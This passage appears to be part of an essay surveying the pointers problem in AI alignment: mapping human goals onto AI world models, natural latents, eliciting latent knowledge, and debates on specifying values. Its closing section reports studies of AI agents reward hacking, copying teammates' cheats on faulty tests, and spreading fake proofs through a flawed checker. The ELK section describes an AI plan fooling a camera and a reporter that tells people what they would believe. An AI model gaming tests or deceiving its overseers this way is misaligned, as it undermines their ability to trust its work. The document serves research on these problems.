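Demski's main example of that mismatch is depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might model all of those links in detail and have no variable for depression. It could probably help more than any doctor, yet "cure depression" would refer to nothing in its model. The AI would be wrong to aim at convincing people that they are cured, and if it went back to the cruder human model, it would lose the benefit of its more detailed one.

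Wentworth proposes finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski worries that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI shouldn't settle for the least bad one. He would prefer an AI that uses whatever models people believe track the things they care about. For example, a patient can trust a brilliant psychiatrist to judge how depressed the patient is without understanding the psychiatrist's theory, as long as the patient believes the psychiatrist's judgment tracks the truth. Agreement with the patient's own judgment would be a bad standard, because an AI could achieve it by deception. Demski's proposal deals with a missing variable, but it depends on people being able to recognize which models deserve trust. They can check a psychiatrist's training and results, but an advanced AI may be much harder to check.

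At first sight, an AI has nothing to do for ghosts that don't exist, so Demski revised the ghost example. He imagines someone whose whole morality is about pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors, and who is honest and hardworking for that reason. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person might keep the same values without the explanation, drop every value that the ghosts justified, or try to work out which values would have developed anyway. The person isn't confident that their first reaction would be right, so an AI can't just predict that reaction and act on it. One reader replied that few people are like this, because most of the reasons people have for protecting their families don't involve ghosts and would survive the discovery.

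### Kosoy's interpretation map

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Wentworth's essay and judged the question important but not very new, because de Blanc had already asked how to carry a utility function from one model to another. Kosoy also thought the essay left out the fact that people learn. A person has a range of hypotheses about the world instead of one fixed model, so a person's utility function has to apply to all of them.

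Kosoy's solution begins with a base model, which has a set of states and a reward r for each state. The base model is deliberately loose, in that it limits how states can change without fixing the exact probabilities. Every hypothesis about the world is then a more detailed model that comes with an interpretation map, ι. The map assigns each detailed state to a state of the base model, and the detailed model has to respect the base model's limits on change. The reward for a detailed state s is the reward of the base state it maps to:

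reward of s = r(ι(s)), or r∘ι for short

For example, a dog owner's base model might have two states, "well" with a reward of 1 and "ill" with a reward of 0. A veterinarian's hypothesis might have three: no virus, virus without symptoms, and virus with a fever. If ι maps "no virus" to "well" and "virus with a fever" to "ill," the owner's goal applies to states the owner has never heard of.

The formula looks like de Blanc's U∘φ, but de Blanc had to search for his map after the agent changed its model, while Kosoy allows only hypotheses that already include a map. This keeps the goal meaningful but does not determine which map is right. Two hypotheses could predict exactly the same observations but give different rewards because one maps the symptomless dog to "well" and the other maps it to "ill." Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn in such cases. The base model also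 never changes, so if it includes ghosts, every hypothesis must include some way to determine the ghosts' condition.

Kosoy wants such an AI to adopt both the person's range of hypotheses and the person's utility function, so that the person has good reason to run it. But an AI with the same beliefs and goals as the person seems to have no advantage over them. Kosoy answers that it can have different sensors and ways of acting. These can include a computer it can program, which in effect lets it consider a richer set of hypotheses.

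### An alien who understands happiness and doesn't care

A commenter on Wentworth's essay questioned how much solving the pointers problem would achieve. You could talk with an alien about happiness until you both agreed on what the word refers to, and the alien might still not care whether humans are happy. The commenter wanted to treat this as a separate "motivation problem," and expected an advanced AI to learn what our concepts refer to if we explained them in English.

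Wentworth answered that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI's model, the designers still need a way to pick it out so that they can direct the AI's training at it. He described an AI trained to maximize how often a user presses a button. The user promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may understand exactly what the user wants and still provide a design with a harmful side effect that the user won't notice until after pressing the button. Wentworth agreed that getting an AI to follow a specification is a separate task. For him, the pointers problem is to produce a specification worth following.

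Another participant pointed out that the alien could understand the word in either of two senses. Its concept might refer to the same things in the world as ours, or the alien might only have become very good at predicting how people use the word. Agreement in conversation is evidence of good prediction, but the concepts might still differ.

The critic is right that an agent can share our concepts without sharing our goals, and Wentworth's original definition doesn't clearly separate the two. But they are connected, because designers can't reliably train an agent to care about happiness if they don't know what happiness corresponds to in its model.

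### When two models must share a variable

Wentworth has since worked with David Lorell on the conditions under which a match is certain to exist. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), they consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions using different models. They ask when Alice can be sure, without knowing which latent variable Bob uses, that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knows the value of his variable can work out the value of hers.

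The theorem concerns two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and makes two assumptions. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in those parts. And each agent's latent variable, Λ, explains the whole connection between the parts, so that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

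Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies a redundancy condition, which requires that either part alone is enough to work out its value:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The theorem states that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. Measuring either of two small regions some distance apart gives almost exactly the same temperature, so the redundancy condition holds. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one region from the motion of the molecules in the other, so the mediation condition holds too. Suppose Bob is an alien with no word for temperature, but his model still predicts both regions and explains why they are connected. His latent variable must account for everything the two regions have in common, including the temperature, so it must determine the temperature.

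The other direction follows because Bob can choose any latent variable that satisfies mediation. A complete description of X₁ trivially does, and so does one of X₂. Alice's variable must be a function of whichever he chooses, so it must be possible to work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

Real variables satisfy the conditions only approximately, but the theorem still holds with a bounded error. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Seeing the second batch nearly always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the coin's bias is therefore left with at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

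If a person's goal is about a natural latent, an AI with a better model should have something the goal can refer to. But many pairs of observables have no natural latent, and the person and the AI may make different predictions, for example if the person believes in ghosts. They may also observe different things. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that differ only in that one has a color camera and the other a black-and-white camera, and only the first would probably form a concept of blue. Wentworth and Lorell note that even when a match exists, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

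The redundancy condition excludes some of the cases that motivated the pointers problem. In the example of the two plans, news reports don't reveal how many people came to harm, so that number can't be a natural latent between the reports and anything else. It might be one between hospital records and a census, if each were complete enough to give the number by itself. De Blanc's corridor had a similar limitation, since the goal that was translated successfully was the one whose success the agent could see.

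In *The Plan* (2025), a yearly progress report, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He says the theory describes what information a high-level model needs to pass along, but explains much less about how to represent that information or what laws relate high-level variables to one another. He calls the question of how a trained neural network represents the structure of its environment "wide open," and designers would need the answer to find a concept inside a network. A commenter doubted that the approach would reach the concepts that matter most, because love and humor may be natural for human brains and much less so for an AI.

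*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) identifies other gaps in the theory. It notes that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to a few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It also finds the connection between the mathematics and the examples too loose, and calls for a clearer distinction between a category, such as dogs, and an individual, such as a dog named Fido. To address these gaps, it proposes working carefully through a varied list of concepts, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. One reader suggested adding honesty. People who set poisoned bait for ants don't think they are lying to the ants, and the reader worried that a superintelligent AI might see its dealings with people in the same way.

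### Whether separate networks form matching concepts

Researchers can test whether different learners arrive at the same concepts by comparing neural networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that networks represent their inputs in similar ways even when they learn from different data or for different purposes, and that the similarity increases as networks get larger and perform better. The "Platonic representation hypothesis," proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, is that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

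Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much of this similarity is real. They compared 204 pairs of networks, each a vision network and a language model, using 1,024 pictures with matching texts. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. If the two networks organize the world alike, the points for the pictures should be arranged much like the points for the texts.

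Larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. They use longer lists of numbers, which raises some scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures and texts no longer matched, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

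After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The correlation between one standard similarity score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score based on neighbors. For each picture, this score takes the ten nearest pictures in the vision network and the ten nearest texts in the language model, and counts how many items appear in both sets. Two unrelated networks would share about 1 percent of these neighbors. More capable networks were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

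This gives some support to Wentworth's expectation that different minds will notice the same patterns, at least for things that appear in pictures and captions. The theorem would provide stronger support, because two networks can agree that pictures of dogs belong near one another even if neither has a variable that determines the other's. Similar representations also don't imply similar use. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found a similarity of 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterward. It used a type of score that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the drop is more informative than the high starting figure.

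The networks' concepts might also match one another but not ours. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two networks could learn the same internal distinction even though people have no adequate way to describe it.

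## AI systems trained on human language: what they know and what they pursue

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it is more likely than most systems to acquire concepts that match ours. People can also give it a task in words. Cohen saw no clear way to do this with a program that selects actions. By 2026, agents built on language models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working from instructions in ordinary English.

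In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew how to train a system to pursue particular things in its environment. Training adjusts a network to improve a number calculated from data. He thinks this can at best align the network with "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward." He accepts that a trained system might end up with a goal about the world, as people partly did under evolution, but thinks this would happen by accident.

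He also expects a system's knowledge to be more reliable than its goals, because training corrects the wrong predictions that false beliefs produce. But a system with the wrong goal may get a perfect score on every training case, leaving nothing to correct. He therefore expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its goals do.

Completed tasks can't establish which goal an agent has. An agent whose goal is working software and an agent whose goal is software that passes the tests will usually write the same program. Better evidence would come from examining what a system knows, or from giving it tasks in which the tests are wrong.

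### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The environment in their theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one in full. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching certain states in order, and it can include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

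Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state. Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate P, with this limit on the error:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an action has a 50 percent chance of working and the agent does 90 percent as well as the best possible agent. If the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, its choices reveal that probability to within about 0.11. With 501 steps, the error is at most about 0.03.

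The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, if a lever sometimes opens a door, the agent could choose between a goal that requires the door to open more than six times in ten and one that requires six times or fewer. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so repeating the choice with different numbers narrows down how often the lever works.

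Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action, since such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing any of these probabilities.

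In this setting the agent sees everything, so a goal about the world is also a goal about its observations. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it saw only part of its environment. They also prove only that the agent's choices contain a world model, not how the agent uses it. The theorem makes it harder to believe that a very capable agent could lack knowledge of its surroundings, but giving it a goal about something hidden still requires finding that knowledge in the agent.

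### The diamond vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about how to get such hidden knowledge out of a system. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes a plan for operating the machinery and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good.

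Some plans made by the AI guarding the diamond are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor must have represented the trick somehow to predict the video correctly. The owner could add more cameras, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool those too, so the owner would have to keep adding sensors.

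Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. They add a reporter to the network, a second part that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People train it on cases simple enough for them to know the right answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder cases. This training could produce either a "direct translator", which converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

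| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, where both reporters get a perfect score. Cases like the third row can't be used for training because people would label them wrongly. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training videos, for example, the direct translator loses 100 points and the human simulator loses none, because it also predicts the mistakes. This is the same ambiguity as in Cohen's box, with human belief in place of the camera.

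The direct translator also has to solve the pointers problem. A person's model might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag." The predictor might instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. This translation is easy because a program can search the points for the diamond. With a less convenient model, the translator would again face the problem of ontology identification.

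But Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a failure if they can describe one plausible case in which it goes wrong. They don't show that real training would produce a human simulator, and they think direct translation could plausibly be the most natural way for a network to answer.

In the table's first and third rows, the camera shows the same thing but the direct translator's answers differ. One proposed fix is therefore for trainers to favor reporters whose answers are harder to predict. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that could do well on this measure by answering at random. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which tries to detect when the network predicts as usual that the camera will show a diamond but reaches that prediction in an unusual way.

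EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that people who want to know what information a model contains most often ask it. They can also train a small program, called a probe, to read the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In an early case from 2022, cited by Richens and colleagues, researchers read the state of a game board from the activations of a network that played the game. Researchers can then change those activations and see whether the network moves as if the board had changed. This is good evidence that a network can represent things behind its data. But the researchers knew the true state of the board and could train their probe on it, which the vault's owner in the third row can't do.

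### Barnett's argument about human values

Someone who can fully describe an outcome has no hidden facts to uncover and needs only a way to judge it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made judging outcomes much easier than researchers at MIRI had expected. He thought these researchers had predicted difficulty both in specifying a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and in getting an AI to care about that function.

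Barnett's evidence was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when that differed from what they literally said. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI had illustrated the danger with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that. He argued that people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and use the answer, whereas a system that merely understood values might lie or say nothing. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

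Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences, not just its predictive model. He had stressed how complicated human values are because that complexity makes them harder to get into the preferences. Barnett answered that he had not claimed otherwise about prediction, and that Yudkowsky was responding to an argument Barnett had not made.

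Other commenters disputed how useful GPT-4's judgment would be. One pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another thought the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model built into the AI could follow its whole train of thought.

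A third reply was that a better world model makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose that in a crude model the right goal takes 40 bits to describe, and a wrong goal with the same training score takes 30. In a better model they might take 15 and 5. If training favors simple goals as AIXI favors short programs, the wrong goal is about a thousand times as likely as the right one in both cases, because it is 10 bits shorter in each.

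Barnett seems right that specifying values has become easier, at least for outcomes that someone can describe. But a language model can judge only the description it receives. In Wentworth's example of the two plans, the model would read the same news reports as everyone else and choose the plan that harms more people.

Even with a perfect judge, the designers would still face the problem of Cohen's box, because the agent could try to control how the judgment reaches it. Yudkowsky made a similar objection in a later exchange with Barnett. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and other AI tools can help. How well such checking works depends partly on what agents do when the check is faulty.

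### Agents that cheat on faulty tests

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to achieve. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study in which reward hacking during training led to misaligned behavior in other situations. The models had learned about the hacks either from their instructions or from extra training on artificial documents. Outside researchers had neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated both versions with open models and found some of the same effect. This complicates Turner's picture of the robot that learns to care about trash, because training that rewards a cheat can strengthen something much broader than that cheat.

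Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied models whose weights no longer changed. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring a program to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly, by submitting a correct program or reporting the faulty test, or dishonestly, by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

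The study comprised 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in all, counting an agent again for each round it played. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and its behavior depended heavily on what else it saw:

| What the agent saw besides the task | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A sentence stating that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
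| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from separate experiments, so only the large differences mean much. Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped most when nothing had marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unmarked cheat, compared with 82 percent when the cheat had been marked as accepted.

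The idea that the agents' real goal was to pass the tests fits the second row, where the added sentence states what earns acceptance, but it fits the first row badly. An agent working alone could also see the tests and run its code against them, yet it rarely cheated.

Vaid considers two other explanations. One is that an agent may take the word "accepted" as permission. It might still be trying to do what its users want, but be wrong about what they allow. Agents often gave this reason in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behavior. The effect of the audit note is better evidence, because the note changed the cheat's status without changing the code.

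Vaid also used a probe to look for permission inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The probe learned to distinguish activations produced when a model was told it could cheat from those produced when it worked alone. On a scale where working alone is 0 and explicit permission is 1, seeing an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and seeing the same cheat unmarked scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap (0.36 to 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.47), so this is weak support. The probe also learned from examples in which people knew whether they had given permission, just as the vault's reporter learns from easy cases.

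The other explanation is that a teammate's cheat shows the agent a method that works. Language models readily copy solutions they have been shown, and in one experiment most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. They also copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 times out of 84, compared with 11), a difference that permission alone doesn't explain.

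Much of the tendency to cheat seems to have come from the conversation. On a second problem, with no teammates' work in view, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. If the agents had a fixed goal, it led to very different behavior after small changes in what they read.

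Copies of one model can also behave in opposite ways at the same time. The technology site tbreak described a September 2026 case study by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind, who set 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake proofs had spread to all the remaining problems. Other agents examined the fakes, warned the others and filed complaints, although no person had alerted them.

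Some agents do more than copy a cheat they have seen. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that a large group of agents broke the rules of an OpenAI evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

A current AI system can follow a stated rule even when a test rewards breaking it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, so it had noticed the fault and followed the instruction anyway. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another 2026 study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The rule in Vaid's test also named the forbidden act, and anyone could tell whether the agent had obeyed by reading the submitted code, whereas the owner of the diamond vault has no such check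 on a plan that fools the camera.
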